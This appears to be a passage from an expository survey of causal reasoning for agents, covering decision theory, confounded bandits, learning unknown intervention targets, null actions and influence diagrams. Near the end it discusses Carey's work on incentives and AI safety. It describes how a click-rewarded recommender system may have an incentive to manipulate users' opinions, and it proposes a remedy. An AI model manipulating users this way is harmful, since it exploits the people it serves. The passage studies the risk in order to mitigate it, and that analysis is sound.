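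Stern doesn't claim that either idea is true. He remarks that if the stronger one is naive, this may be the start of a new argument against causal decision theory's advice. The stronger idea is hard to believe of a heavy smoker deciding whether to light a cigarette.

### Independent of some causes but not of others

An agent may simply be unsure whether it is intervening. A tempting rule is to calculate the value of each act both ways and weight the results by the probability c that the choice is an intervention. In Newcomb's problem with a 95% predictor, taking both boxes is better by $1,000 if the player is intervening and worse by $899,000 if she isn't. She should therefore take both only if

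c × 1,000 > (1 − c) × 899,000

which requires c to be more than 899/900, or about 99.9%. Stern imagines 100 players, ten of whom have a kind of free will that makes their choices independent of what the predictor knows. None of the players can tell whether they are among the ten. Each should set c at 0.1 and, by this rule, take one box.

But Stern rejects the rule because it treats being an intervention as all or nothing. His example is Moriah, who is thinking of dyeing her skin yellow for a Halloween costume. She knows that iron deficiency causes both yellowish skin and fatigue, and that children obsessed with Halloween tend both to have yellowish skin and to be unpopular. Her decision might well come from such an obsession, but it doesn't come from a lack of iron. If she is only partly confident that she is intervening, then under the rule she should give some weight to the correlation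 between yellow skin and fatigue, which makes no sense.

Stern solves this by giving the agent's intention its own variable in the graph and averaging over hypotheses about what causes it. Some of these hypotheses include an arrow from the obsession to her intention, but none include an arrow from iron deficiency to her intention. Deciding to dye her skin may then be evidence that she will be unpopular, but not that she will be tired.

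Whether a choice is an intervention seems to depend on the outcome being considered. Moriah's decision meets Woodward's fourth condition with respect to fatigue but may fail it with respect to popularity. An agent therefore has to check each outcome it cares about separately, considering both what produced the decision and what the act does.

The theory implies that if Fisher's gene might influence the decision to smoke, the correlation between smoking and cancer should count against smoking. Most philosophers think it should not. The theory does agree with most of them about an example from the philosopher Andy Egan, in which somebody can press a button that kills all psychopaths. She wants the psychopaths dead but doesn't want to die herself, and she believes that only a psychopath would press the button. If she regards pressing it as an intervention and starts out confident that she isn't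 a psychopath, she should press it, but most people think she shouldn't.

One defence of Pearl's view is that an agent whose decision is not an intervention isn't really deciding, so the standards of rational choice don't apply to it. Stern replies, following the philosopher Michael Dummett, that the agent doesn't know what it will do and will do whatever it decides, which is enough to give it a decision to make. Dummett's point seems decisive for anyone designing an agent, because the agent has to do something even if its choice is "not genuine", and the defence gives no guidance on what that should be.

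### Knowing the outcome in advance

An independent choice can also become correlated with things it doesn't affect if the agent already has evidence about the result. Stern describes a pregnant woman who learns from an oracle that her baby will be born underweight. Smoking can cause low birth weight, and so can a genetic condition that is much more dangerous to the baby.

Suppose, to simplify, that 10% of babies have the condition and that a baby is underweight exactly when it has the condition or its mother smokes. If the woman smokes, the oracle's news is no evidence about the condition, so its probability stays at 10%. If she doesn't smoke, its probability is 100%, because nothing else could make the baby underweight. Smoking therefore looks like a way to protect the baby, although it can't change the baby's genes. The correlation would appear even if her decision were a perfect intervention,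 because she is conditioning on a common effect of her decision and the condition. The same can happen to an agent that predicts its own action before deciding on it.

In *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice*, Stern proposes a different way to take account of such evidence. The woman should reason as if something independent of both her decision and the baby's genes had caused the low weight. The probability of the condition is then 10% whatever she does, and she has no reason to smoke. This restores the causal theorists' answer, but it requires her to disregard what the oracle's news suggests about her baby's genes.

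### A casino that exploits its customers' habits

Some evidential theorists think that smoking would be reasonable if Fisher's hypothesis were true. The philosopher Ellery Eells argued that a gene could affect the decision only through what the smoker wants and believes. If she notices that she craves a cigarette, her decision gives her no further evidence about her genes. In the graph "gene → craving → decision", the decision is independent of the gene once the craving is known. This "tickle defence" doesn't cover every case, because a predictor might also know, for example, whether the player tends to act on her inclinations.

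A craving can also be useful information, as *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015) shows with a casino example. The example is a bandit problem, which is a repeated choice between options with unknown payoffs. The casino has two kinds of slot machine, and which kind attracts a gambler depends on whether he is drunk and whether the machines are flashing their lights. The casino knows this and makes each machine pay less to gamblers who would naturally choose it.

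| How the gambler chooses a machine | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Follows his inclination | 15% |
| Tosses a coin | 30% |
| Goes against his inclination | 45% |

Let H stand for the conditions that the gambler doesn't take into account. They affect his inclination and, through the casino's settings, his chance of winning:

H → inclination → choice → win, and H → win

In passive data, people who play either machine win 15% of the time. In a randomised experiment, each machine pays out 30% of the time, so P(win | do(machine 1)) and P(win | do(machine 2)) are equal. An agent that planned with the experimental figures would have no reason to prefer either machine. It would know that the 15% was due to a confounder and would discard it, as it would the correlation between a barometer and a storm.

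The 30% is an average of two groups, though. If half of the gamblers lean towards each machine, then for machine 1

0.30 = 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.45

The first half wanted machine 1, and the second half wanted machine 2 but got machine 1 from the coin. A gambler who feels drawn to machine 1 should therefore play machine 2, and vice versa.

An agent could work out the 45% before anybody had deliberately gone against an inclination. The 15% comes from the passive data and the 30% from the experiment, which leaves only one unknown in the equation. Neither kind of data would be enough alone. Bareinboim and colleagues conclude that a rational agent needs both to do well in some realistic bandit problems with hidden confounders. With more than two machines, one equation would not be enough to find all the unknowns. Experimenters could instead ask each gambler which machine he wants, write down the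 answer and only then assign him a machine at random.

The gambler can't see how H affects the payouts, but he can observe his inclination, which is an effect of H. If he notes his inclination and then overrides it, he keeps the information, just as somebody who reads a barometer before pushing the needle still knows the original reading. If he tosses a coin without noticing which machine he wanted, he makes his choice independent of H but misses out on 15 percentage points.

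The method assumes that the casino keeps setting its payouts by the gamblers' first inclinations. If the casino learned that they had begun to do the opposite, it could reverse the settings, and going against an inclination would then win only 15% of the time.

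## Can an agent find out that its actions have effects outside its model?

In the casino, passive data and a randomised experiment together revealed something that neither showed alone. The farmer with the salty well can combine passive and experimental data in a similar way to measure the salt's effect without knowing the salt is there.

Suppose the farmer chooses at random how much to pump each season, and the pump adds that much to whatever moisture the weather provides. The amount he chooses doesn't depend on the weather or the soil, so if yield varies with pumping, pumping must be the cause. Mooij, Magliacane and Claassen (2016), in *Joint Causal Inference from Multiple Contexts*, prove this for randomised trials in general, provided that the outcome doesn't affect the treatment, the two have no common cause, and nobody has selected the cases by their results. The farmer finds that yield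 falls by 1 for each unit he pumps, which is the total effect of pumping on yield.

His passive records have a slope of 2. If that slope is the effect of moisture on yield, then

total effect = effect through moisture + effect by other routes

−1 = 2 + c

c = −3

He now knows that pumping lowers his yield by 3 units through some route that isn't in his model, but he doesn't know what that route is.

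### A confounder can produce the same mismatch

The subtraction assumes that moisture and yield had no confounder in the records. Suppose instead that the well is clean, that extra moisture harms this crop, and that wet years are also mild. Mild weather helps the crop so much that wet years have good harvests anyway. Let W be the mildness of the year, I the amount of pumping and E the part of the moisture that has nothing to do with either:

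X = W + E + I

Y = −X + 6W + N

If W and E vary equally widely and there is no pumping, a year with one extra unit of moisture is on average half a unit milder than usual. Its yield is therefore higher by −1 + 6 × 0.5 = 2, which matches the farmer's records.

| | Effect of moisture | Added by the confounder | Pump's effect by other routes | Slope in passive data | Slope when pumping is random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
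| Salty well | 2 | 0 | −3 | 2 | −1 |
| Clean well, wet years are mild | −1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | −1 |

The farmer has two measurements and three unknowns. Analyzing moisture and pumping together doesn't help, because yield averages 2X − 3I in both cases. In the mild-years case, the −3 appears because a field that needed the pump to reach a given moisture was probably in a less mild year than a field that reached it through rain. If every variable follows a bell curve, the two explanations can fit all these data equally well.

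The farmer doesn't need to tell the two cases apart to decide about this pump, since running it lowers the yield either way. He does need to before he pays for a new well, because clean water would raise the yield in the first case and lower it in the second.

One way to find out is to set the moisture by a second method. Suppose he also waters some fields with random amounts of rainwater from a tank.

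| | Yield per unit from the well | Yield per unit from the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Salty well | −1 | +2 |
| Clean well, wet years are mild | −1 | −1 |

He randomised both methods, so mild weather can't make them disagree. If moisture has the same effect whatever its source, a disagreement means that at least one method has a side channel. Agreement is weaker evidence, because the tank and the well might share a fault, such as a pipe that leaches metal into the water. Economists make a similar comparison, called an overidentification test, when they have two instruments for the same variable.

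The farmer could also check a variable that the pump shouldn't affect, which epidemiologists call a negative control. In his model, pumping changes only moisture and yield, so the amount of salt in the soil should not depend on his random draws. If the salt rises with pumping, the pump does something that the model omits, regardless of the weather. He would still have to learn whether salt matters to the crop. If the salt didn't change, he would have ruled out only the routes that involve salt.

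Some data can rule out a confounder and a side channel together. Mooij and colleagues imagine a researcher who wants to know whether violent computer games make pupils aggressive. A government has banned the most violent games, and some schools have programmes to encourage social behaviour. Suppose that aggression fell after the ban, but that among pupils who play for the same number of hours, at schools with the same policy, the ban made no difference. If the ban reduced aggression by some route other than playing time, a difference would remain. A difference would also remain if a taste for violence caused both the playing and the aggression, because a pupil who plays for four hours a day despite the ban probably has a stronger taste for violence than one who played that much before it. So unless two effects cancel exactly, playing causes aggression and no confounder affects both. The farmer's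 data fail this test, because pumping still predicts yield once he knows the moisture, but the failure doesn't show which assumption is wrong.

### Learning which variables an action changes

The farmer had to consider only one action and one outcome, but biologists often have many variables, any of which an action might change. They add chemicals to cells without knowing everything the chemicals affect, and gene-editing tools sometimes cut DNA in unintended places.

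In *Exact Bayesian structure learning from uncertain interventions*, Daniel Eaton and Kevin Murphy add a node to the causal graph for each intervention. They learn where its arrows go at the same time as they learn the arrows between the ordinary variables. No arrow may point into an intervention node.

The method looks at each variable together with its parents. A single set of probabilities should fit both the treated and the untreated cells unless the chemical changes the variable's mechanism, in which case each group needs its own set. Two sets can always fit at least as closely as one, but Bayesian scoring penalises the extra parameters, so the second set improves the score only if the groups differ clearly.

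The method also separates direct effects from indirect ones. The level of a protein downstream of the chemical's target will change, but the mechanism that sets that level stays the same. In a longer paper, *Belief net structure learning from uncertain interventions*, Eaton and Murphy apply the method to the activity of 271 genes in cells with seven types of cancer, and report that it picks out the genes that the mutations affected first.

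The method works only if each action leaves most mechanisms unchanged. Eaton and Murphy explain that if an action could change every mechanism, nobody could combine the data from before and after it.

Eaton and Murphy tested the method on measurements of 11 proteins in human immune cells, with 600 cells in each of nine conditions. Six conditions used a chemical meant to act on a specific protein, and the method found the intended target of five of the six chemicals. It also found that the chemicals typically changed some of the target's neighbours. For example, one that inhibits PIP2 also seemed to act directly on PLCγ, which is next to PIP2 in the accepted network. Eaton and Murphy think this is biologically plausible, since some of the chemicals work by altering substances that nobody measured.

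The model with learned targets predicted the data much better than one that assumed perfect interventions, but it agreed less well with the network that biologists accept. Its score for the arrows between proteins was 0.71, against 0.82 for the model that assumed perfect interventions, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.5 is chance. The better predictions seem the stronger evidence, because the accepted network contains unmeasured substances and may not be entirely right.

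Mooij and colleagues extend the idea from interventions to any difference in circumstances. Their "joint causal inference" adds a node for each experimental condition, such as a drug, the laboratory or the time of day. The researcher pools all the data and runs an ordinary discovery algorithm, adding the assumption that the system doesn't affect the conditions. The arrows out of a condition's node show what that condition changes directly. If the algorithm allows for hidden confounders or feedback, the combined method does too.

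### One algorithm, step by step

Squires, Wang and Uhler (2019), in *Permutation-Based Causal Structure Learning with Unknown Intervention Targets*, describe an algorithm called UT-IGSP. It needs passive data as well as data from each action. In outline it works like this:

1. Put the variables in any order.
2. Using only the passive data, draw an arrow from an earlier variable to a later one if the two remain dependent after accounting for all the other variables that come before the later one.
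3. For each action, test whether each variable's distribution, given its parents in this graph, differs between the passive data and the action's data. Count every variable that differs as a target of the action.
4. Add the number of arrows to the number of targets. This is the score, and lower is better.
5. Look for a better graph by reversing arrows between variables that otherwise have the same parents. If a series of reversals leads to a lower score, continue from there. If none does, stop.

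Counting arrows favours graphs that fit the passive data without unnecessary connections. Counting targets helps find the direction of the arrows, because a wrong graph can make a mechanism seem to change when it didn't. Counting targets also makes it harder to rely on the excuse Sofia gave Omar, that his action must have disturbed something else, because every extra target makes the score worse.

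To see how the scores work on the farm, suppose the action is running the pump at one fixed setting, and the soil's natural salt varies a little from year to year, independently of the moisture.

| Situation | Order of the variables | Arrows | Targets | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean well, no confounder | moisture, yield | 1 | moisture | 2 |
| | yield, moisture | 1 | yield, moisture | 3 |
| Salty well, salt not measured | moisture, yield | 1 | moisture, yield | 3 |
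| | yield, moisture | 1 | yield, moisture | 3 |
| Salty well, salt measured | moisture, salt, yield | 2 | moisture, salt | 4 |
| | yield, moisture, salt | 3 | all three | 6 |

With a clean well, the algorithm correctly concludes that moisture affects yield and that the pump acts only on moisture. With a salty well and no measurements of salt, it finds that the pump acts directly on yield as well, but it can no longer determine whether moisture affects yield or the reverse. If the farmer measures salt, the algorithm recovers the full causal structure, in which the pump changes moisture and salt, both affect yield, and the mechanism of yield stays the same.

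Squires and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the algorithm finds the right targets and narrows down the graph as far as would be possible if the targets were known from the start. The proof requires the passive data and two assumptions.

The first assumption is that the variables have no hidden common causes. If wet years are mild and the farmer has no record of how mild each year was, the relation between moisture and yield changes when he turns on the pump, even though the well is clean. The algorithm would count yield as a target and report a side channel that doesn't exist.

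The other assumption is that when an action changes a variable's mechanism, the change shows up whichever other variables one takes into account. Squires and colleagues show what can go wrong with two variables, A and B, where A causes B. In the passive data, B is A plus noise with a variance of 1. The action weakens A's influence by half and raises the variance of the noise to 1.75. If A has a variance of 1, the variance of B is the same as before:

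Before: 1 + 1 = 2

After: 0.25 + 1.75 = 2

B seems unchanged when looked at alone. A graph in which B causes A, and the action changes only A, fits both sets of data just as well. Such perfect balances are rare unless someone arranges them, though a regulator like the thermostat is meant to produce something similar.

In simulations with 100 random graphs of 20 variables, each of five actions had one known target and up to three unknown ones. UT-IGSP recovered the graphs better than GIES and IGSP, which treat the known targets as the only ones. As the number of unknown targets rose, GIES became much worse and IGSP only slightly worse.

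Squires and colleagues also ran their algorithm, UT-IGSP, on the immune-cell data and reached a different conclusion from Eaton and Murphy. UT-IGSP recovered the accepted network about as well as IGSP did, which they took as a sign that the chemicals may have had no unintended targets. This inference seems weak, because IGSP had performed well despite unintended targets in their simulations. Their study and Eaton and Murphy's also used different cells as passive data.

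### Later algorithms for unknown targets

More recent methods relax some of these requirements. *Causal Discovery under Off-Target Interventions* (Choo, Shiragur and Uhler, 2024) models each attempted action as changing a random set of variables, with probabilities that depend on the action attempted. The aim is to identify the causal graph in as few attempts as possible. This model suits gene editing, where the same procedure may cut different sites in different cells.

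For an agent, knowing which variables its actions directly affect may matter more than knowing the whole causal graph. *Test-Time Learning of Causal Structure from Interventional Data* (2026) describes an earlier method, PreDITEr, that learns only these variables, called intervention targets, and not the full causal model.

Two papers from 2026 present methods that learn the graph and the targets together. *SCOUT* (2026) allows feedback loops and actions that alter a mechanism without fully replacing it. *Mixed-Integer Programming for Causal Discovery with Unknown Hard-Intervention Targets* (2026) handles actions that fully replace a mechanism, and lets researchers specify any targets they already know or arrows they know are impossible.

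Hidden confounders remain difficult. *SCOUT* leaves them to future work, as Squires and colleagues did. *Learning Unknown Intervention Targets in Structural Causal Models from Heterogeneous Data* (2023) proves that its algorithm identifies the targets uniquely when there are no hidden confounders. An agent with a surprising result may therefore need to rule out hidden confounders, the other main explanation, before it has a good method for finding side channels.

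### Doing nothing

These methods compare what happens with and without an action, so an agent can use them only if it sometimes stops acting.

Animals face this problem whenever they move. In experiments that Erich von Holst described in 1954, a fly inside a rotating striped cylinder turned its body to follow the stripes. When the fly walked in a stationary cylinder, the same stripes crossed its eyes, but it didn't turn to follow them. According to a standard theory, the nervous system uses a copy of its muscle commands to predict what the animal will sense as a result of its own movement, and treats any difference as coming from outside. When experimenters turned a fly's head upside down so that its eyes swapped sides, the prediction had the wrong sign and the fly spun in circles as soon as it tried to walk.

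People make this kind of mistake too. Pressing gently on an eyeball makes the world appear to jump, although it looks still when the eye muscles move the eye by the same amount. The person causes both movements, but the brain's prediction of what the eye will see seems to leave out the finger's effect.

The theory doesn't explain how the animal learns to make the prediction in the first place, since everything it senses mixes its own effects with outside ones. Wilkins and Stathis (2023), in *Disentangling Reafferent Effects by Doing Nothing*, propose an answer for artificial agents. ("Reafferent" effects are the ones that an agent causes in its own senses.) The agent has a "null action", which means doing nothing, and uses it as a baseline. For an action a and a current observation x,

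effect of a = average next observation after a − average next observation after doing nothing

where both averages start from x.

The agent can seldom try both acting and doing nothing from exactly the same observation, so it trains a neural network to predict how its observations will change, given the current observation and the action. It then uses the network to make two predictions, one for the action it took and one for doing nothing. The prediction for doing nothing is its estimate of the external change, and the difference between the two predictions is its estimate of its own effect. Training compares only the predicted total change with the actual one, not the two parts separately.

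Wilkins and Stathis tested this in three simulated environments. In one, the agent pushed a cart left or right, or did nothing, while a pole balanced on top. The method separated the effect of the push from that of gravity. A walking robot in earlier work learned to predict the effects of its movements on flat ground, but its predictions didn't separate those effects from the effects of Earth's gravity, so Wilkins and Stathis think it would fall over on Mars. In another environment, the agent was a chicken crossing a road in a video game, and the method separated the moving chicken from the moving cars.

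In the hardest test, the agent was on a platform that turned at random while the agent also turned its own view. When the two turned in opposite directions, their effects on what the agent saw largely cancelled, but the method still estimated each effect. The platform's colour made this easier by showing which way the platform was about to turn.

The method measures a total effect, so the farmer would still need his passive records, or another source of moisture, to learn that the pump was acting by a second route.

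The method also assumes that the agent chooses its actions using only what it currently observes. If something it can't observe affects both its choice and what happens next, as with the drunk gamblers, the comparison will be biased. Choosing actions at random avoids this bias. Wilkins and Stathis measure effects only on the next observation and leave longer delays to future work, so an agent that used the method as it stands would miss salt that took several seasons to build up.

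Some agents have no obvious null action. Other researchers had objected that doing nothing also has effects, and Wilkins and Stathis reply that those effects belong to the environment. Their reply is reasonable for a chicken that stands still but less convincing for a central bank, because leaving interest rates unchanged is a decision that people notice and respond to.

### Cobras and a false model that experience corrected

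An agent that never compares its actions in any of these ways still sees their results, so it might expect to discover its mistakes eventually. *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) studies when such an agent does discover them.

The agent doesn't know the true causal model, so it gives a probability to each model it considers possible. In each period it chooses an action based on both the immediate payoff and the value of what it might learn. It then raises the probability of the models that made its observation likely and lowers that of the others.

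Sometimes an agent observes something that is impossible under every model it believes in. It then can't update its beliefs in the ordinary way, because that would require dividing by zero. Halpern and colleagues therefore also specify what the agent would believe after each such surprise, though the agent needn't have thought about this beforehand. They cite research by Bramley and colleagues suggesting that people keep a single causal model in mind and make small changes to it when it fails.

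Their main example is a well-known story from colonial India. A governor who wants fewer cobras offers a bounty for dead ones. The local people hunt cobras, but they also start breeding them for the money, and many of these escape. The true model is

Snakes = 1 − hunting + 2 × breeding

Governor's payoff = −2 × snakes − bounty × hunting

where hunting and breeding are both 1 if there is a bounty and 0 if there isn't. The governor's model is the same except that it leaves out breeding.

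| | Snakes he expects | Payoff he expects | Actual snakes | Actual payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bounty | 1 | −2 | 1 | −2 |
| Bounty | 0 | −1 | 2 | −5 |

The route from the bounty through breeding to the snakes is a side channel. The governor chooses the bounty because he expects −1 instead of −2, but he gets −5. Because 2 snakes were impossible under his model, he has to abandon it. He adopts the true model and withdraws the bounty.

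The governor does so well partly because Halpern and colleagues assume that he will turn to the true model if his own fails. A real governor might instead decide that it had been a good year for snakes, or that the bounty was too small. It also helps that the action that looked best under his false model was the one that would expose it.

### A ritual that experience never corrects

The other example is an imaginary tribe, the Aitions, who perform a ritual before dawn every day because they believe the sun won't rise without it. They value a day with the ritual at 9 and expect a day without it to be worth 0, so they perform it. The sun rises each time, as their model predicts.

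The Aitions could discover their mistake only by skipping the ritual. They are certain of their model, so they expect skipping the ritual to teach them nothing and to have terrible results.

Halpern and colleagues call this a steady state. An agent is in a steady state if its action is the best one given its beliefs and the results never change those beliefs. The governor also ends up in a steady state, in which there is no bounty and the governor's model is true.

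The Aitions' model contains an arrow for an effect that doesn't exist, but an agent can also get stuck with a model that lacks an arrow for a real effect. Suppose the doctor from the drug trial relies on the blinded result, an improvement of 3 points, and thinks the drug's side effects are acceptable only for an improvement of at least 5. She never prescribes it, so she never finds out that her patients would improve by 7. A farmer who overestimates what pumping will do, however, finds out at the first harvest. Agents will tend to discover side channels that spoil actions they thought were good, and to miss those that would have improved actions they rejected.

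### When beliefs settle

Halpern and colleagues prove two results for a world without randomness, where the same action always has the same outcome. One is that an agent in a steady state chooses the action it believes has the highest immediate payoff. It has no reason to give up any of that payoff for information, because it has nothing left to learn from the action it is taking.

The other result is that the agent always reaches a steady state, as long as the true model is among those it could come to believe, even if it initially gives that model zero probability. In a world without randomness, the agent's beliefs change only when an observation rules out a model it had thought possible. It has finitely many models, so this can happen only finitely many times. The proof doesn't show that the agent ends up believing the truth, and the Aitions satisfy all its conditions.

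Neither result holds in general when chance is involved. An agent may keep choosing an inferior action because it might be informative, though it never will be. Its behaviour may also never settle. Halpern and colleagues give an example in which an agent considers two models, both wrong, and repeatedly chooses left or right and either wins or loses.

| | Chance of winning with right | Chance of winning with left |
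|---|---|---|
| Model R | 75% | 50% |
| Model L | 50% | 75% |
| Truth | 50% | 50% |

While the agent believes model R, it goes right. Each win multiplies the odds of R against L by 0.75 / 0.5 = 1.5, and each loss multiplies them by 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5. The agent wins about half the time, so a typical pair of rounds multiplies the odds by 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Eventually it comes to believe model L and starts going left. Then the same thing happens in reverse, and the agent switches back and forth forever.

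Both models allow for wins and losses, so no single result can surprise the agent in the way that made the governor reconsider. The agent could notice that it wins only half the time when it always expects to win three quarters of the time. But its updating only compares the two models with each other and doesn't test whether either is accurate.

The farmer could fall into a similar cycle if every model he considered had a single arrow, from moisture to yield, and differed only in the slope. Each season of pumping would pull his slope estimate down from 2 towards −1. Once it fell below zero, he would stop pumping, and seasons of rain would pull it back up until he started again. He would have plenty of data on both pumping and rain, but no model in which the pump does anything except add water.

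Halpern and colleagues also consider an agent that suspects its list of models is incomplete. It can't say what is missing, but it estimates how likely each action is to produce something it can't explain, and how valuable that discovery would be. This gives it a reason to try actions it would reject based on its current models. The reason is strongest when every familiar action yields little, so the Aitions, who are content with 9 a day, might well continue the ritual.

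## How can an agent draw its own influence into a causal graph?

There are several ways to draw an agent's influence into a causal graph, and each can express something that simpler ones can't. To compare them, suppose the farmer has found out about the salt and wants a model he can plan with. Each season he either runs the pump, which adds one unit of moisture, or leaves it off. The pumped water also adds three units of salt, and each unit of salt lowers the yield by one.

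### An action node

The simplest repair is an action node, a variable that stands for what the agent does, with an arrow to everything the action directly changes. If A is 1 when the pump runs and 0 when it doesn't, the graph is

A → moisture → yield, and A → salt → yield

and the mechanisms are

Moisture = weather + A

Salt = 3A

Yield = 2 × moisture − salt + noise

The farmer can now calculate the effect of do(A = 1), which is 2 − 3 = −1. With his old model, he could only calculate the effect of do(moisture = 1), which he could not carry out. The route through the salt is now an ordinary path in the graph, so it is no longer a side channel. Modularity also holds, because the rule for yield is the same whether the pump is on or off.

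If he also has a tank of rainwater, he can give it its own node, with an arrow to moisture but none to salt. A graph for total cholesterol can likewise have a separate node for each drug.

The farmer's choice may or may not be an intervention, even if the graph has a node for it. If he tends to pump in dry years, the weather affects both A and the yield, so the relationship between pumping and yield in his past records will be confounded.

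### Regime indicators

Pearl's augmented graphs mark directly which mechanisms an agent replaces. Each variable X that somebody might set gets an extra parent F, which is either "idle" or an instruction such as do(x′):

P(X = x | parents of X, F = idle) = the usual mechanism

P(X = x | parents of X, F = do(x′)) = 1 if x = x′, and 0 otherwise

The statistician Philip Dawid uses a similar node, called a regime indicator, to record whether the system is running by itself or somebody is acting on it. The indicator can also switch a variable to a new mechanism that still depends on the variable's parents, as the pump does when it adds to the rain.

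In the farmer's graph, one indicator with the values "pump off" and "pump on" has arrows to moisture and salt. Leaving out an arrow to yield assumes that the pump does not affect yield directly. The algorithms for unknown intervention targets can test such assumptions against data.

Dawid gives the indicator no probability, because it describes the conditions under which everything else happens. This avoids a difficulty from the debate about choice, where an agent unsure of the chances treated its own decision as evidence about them. If the decision has no probability under any hypothesis, making it can't be evidence for one hypothesis over another. But this only builds the causal theorists' answer into the notation, and someone who thinks the decision is evidence will want to give it a probability.

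### Influence diagrams

An influence diagram shows what the agent wants and what it knows when it acts, which neither of the previous two kinds of graph does. It has square decision nodes, diamond-shaped utility nodes for what the agent wants to maximise, and round nodes for everything else. An arrow from a variable into a decision node means that the agent can observe that variable before deciding.

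In *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, Carey (2024) combines influence diagrams with causal models of the kind used so far, an idea he credits to Dawid. Every variable except the decision has a mechanism. The agent supplies the decision's mechanism by choosing a policy, a rule for what to do given what it observes. The diagram then becomes an ordinary causal model, and the do-operator works as usual.

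Suppose the farmer fits a filter, so that pumped water now adds one unit of salt instead of three. Running the pump then raises the yield by 2 − 1 = 1, so he runs it. It also lowers the water in a neighbour's well, which he doesn't care about. If D is his decision and U, his utility, is the yield, the diagram is

D → moisture → U, D → salt → U, D → neighbour's well

### Influence the agent uses, and influence that is a by-product

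The farmer affects all three variables, but only two of those effects make any difference to him. Carey expresses this with the instrumental control incentive. Take a variable W and an alternative decision d. Let W_d be the value that W would have had under d, and let U_(W_d) be the utility if W took that value while the agent still did what its policy recommends. There is an instrumental control incentive on W, given what the agent has observed, if for every optimal policy some d makes

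average of U_(W_d) ≠ average of U

For the farmer, d is leaving the pump off.

| Variable returned to its level without pumping | Farmer's utility |
|---|---|
| None | 2 − 1 = 1 |
| Moisture | 0 − 1 = −1 |
| Salt | 2 − 0 = 2 |
| Neighbour's well | 2 − 1 = 1 |

The farmer has an incentive on moisture and on salt but not on the neighbour's well. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) gives a plain version of the test for an incentive, which is whether it would matter if the agent could choose its influence on a variable separately from its other effects. Salt passes this test because the farmer would choose to add none. So an incentive on a variable doesn't show that the agent wants the effect it is having.

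Carey proves that an instrumental control incentive on W is possible only if a directed path runs from the decision through W to a utility node. If there is such a path, some choice of mechanisms produces the incentive, though the actual mechanisms may not. *Incentives from a causal perspective* describes a Mr Jones who cares about his grass and would like to control the weather, but has no instrumental control incentive on it because no path leads from his decision to the weather.

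Carey's impact incentive is broader than the instrumental control incentive because it also covers an agent's influence on a variable when that influence is only a side effect and doesn't help the agent gain utility. The agent therefore has an impact incentive on the neighbour's well, but no instrumental control incentive. The neighbour will care about the impact incentive, because the well runs low whether or not that helps the agent.

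Carey applies these ideas to a system that chooses which posts to show people and is rewarded for clicks. The posts affect users' opinions, which in turn affect their clicks, so the system may have an instrumental control incentive on opinions. For example, it might get more clicks by making people emotional, if that makes them easier to predict. Carey proposes rewarding the system instead for the clicks it would have received from users who had seen only inert posts, which don't change opinions. Opinions then no longer lie on a path to the system's utility.

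This remedy removes a reason to manipulate people, but the posts still change opinions. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) also warns that if a variable without an incentive moves closely with one that has an incentive, the agent may behave just as if it wanted to control both.

### A node for each mechanism

An influence diagram leaves the farmer's policy for him to choose. It has no arrow to show that fitting the filter changed his policy from leaving the pump off to running it. A mechanised graph can show this because it adds a node for each variable's mechanism, written with a tilde. D̃ is the farmer's policy, and S̃ is how much salt the pumped water adds. The farmer changes his policy when he learns that S̃ has changed, so the graph contains the arrow S̃ → D̃.

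Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, explain these graphs with a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse decides to go left or right, which is D. The floor is icy, so its position X matches its decision with probability p = 0.75, and otherwise it slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The mouse's utility U is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. If it tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is

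0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

The chance is 0.3 if it tries to go left. Changing p or q can reverse the choice.

| p (goes where it intends) | q (cheese on the right) | Chance if it tries right | Chance if it tries left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | right |

The ordinary arrows are D → X → U. The mechanism nodes are the decision rule D̃, the slipperiness X̃ (which is p) and the cheese's location Ũ (which is q). Each mechanism has an arrow to its own variable. The graph also has X̃ → D̃ and Ũ → D̃, because the mouse changes its rule if it learns that the slipperiness or the cheese's location has changed.

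If someone made the mouse equally likely to get cheese wherever it ended up, it would have no reason to adjust to the ice, and the arrow X̃ → D̃ would disappear. This is because the mouse cares about its position only as a means to the cheese. No similar change removes the other arrow into D̃, Ũ → D̃, because U affects no other variable. That arrow disappears only if the mouse's decision stops having any effect. Kenton and colleagues call such an arrow "terminal" and use terminal arrows to find the agents in a system. A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow enters its mechanism, and a utility if one leaves its mechanism.

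The test reflects their definition of an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. By this definition, a thermostat is not an agent, because it would behave the same way if somebody rewired the heater to cool the house. A thermostat together with its designers is an agent, because the designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring.

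A mechanised graph also separates two kinds of change that are easy to confuse in an influence diagram. If somebody moves the cheese permanently, the mouse can learn this over many trials and adapt, so the change belongs at Ũ. If somebody moves it for a single trial without warning, the mouse follows its old rule, so the change belongs at U. A government that changes its inflation policy makes the first kind of change. Lucas's objection to the forecasting models could be drawn as an arrow from the government's rule to the decision rules of households and firms.

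Arrows between mechanisms break the usual form of modularity because replacing one mechanism changes another. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this and keep a weaker assumption, that terminal arrows enter only the mechanisms of decisions. This allows the mouse to adapt to the ice but rules out the ice adapting to the mouse in order to bring about some result.

Treating a decision as a fixed mechanism can hide an agent's influence. An online summary of *Discovering Agents* describes a learning system with two parts. A critic aims to estimate correctly how much reward each action will bring, and an actor chooses actions using those estimates. If a diagram shows the critic as the only agent, neither the state of the world nor the reward lies on a path from the critic's decision to its utility. The path criterion then implies that the system isn't trying to influence either of them, though the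 two parts together are. The correct graph has two agents, and Carey's incentive applies to only one.

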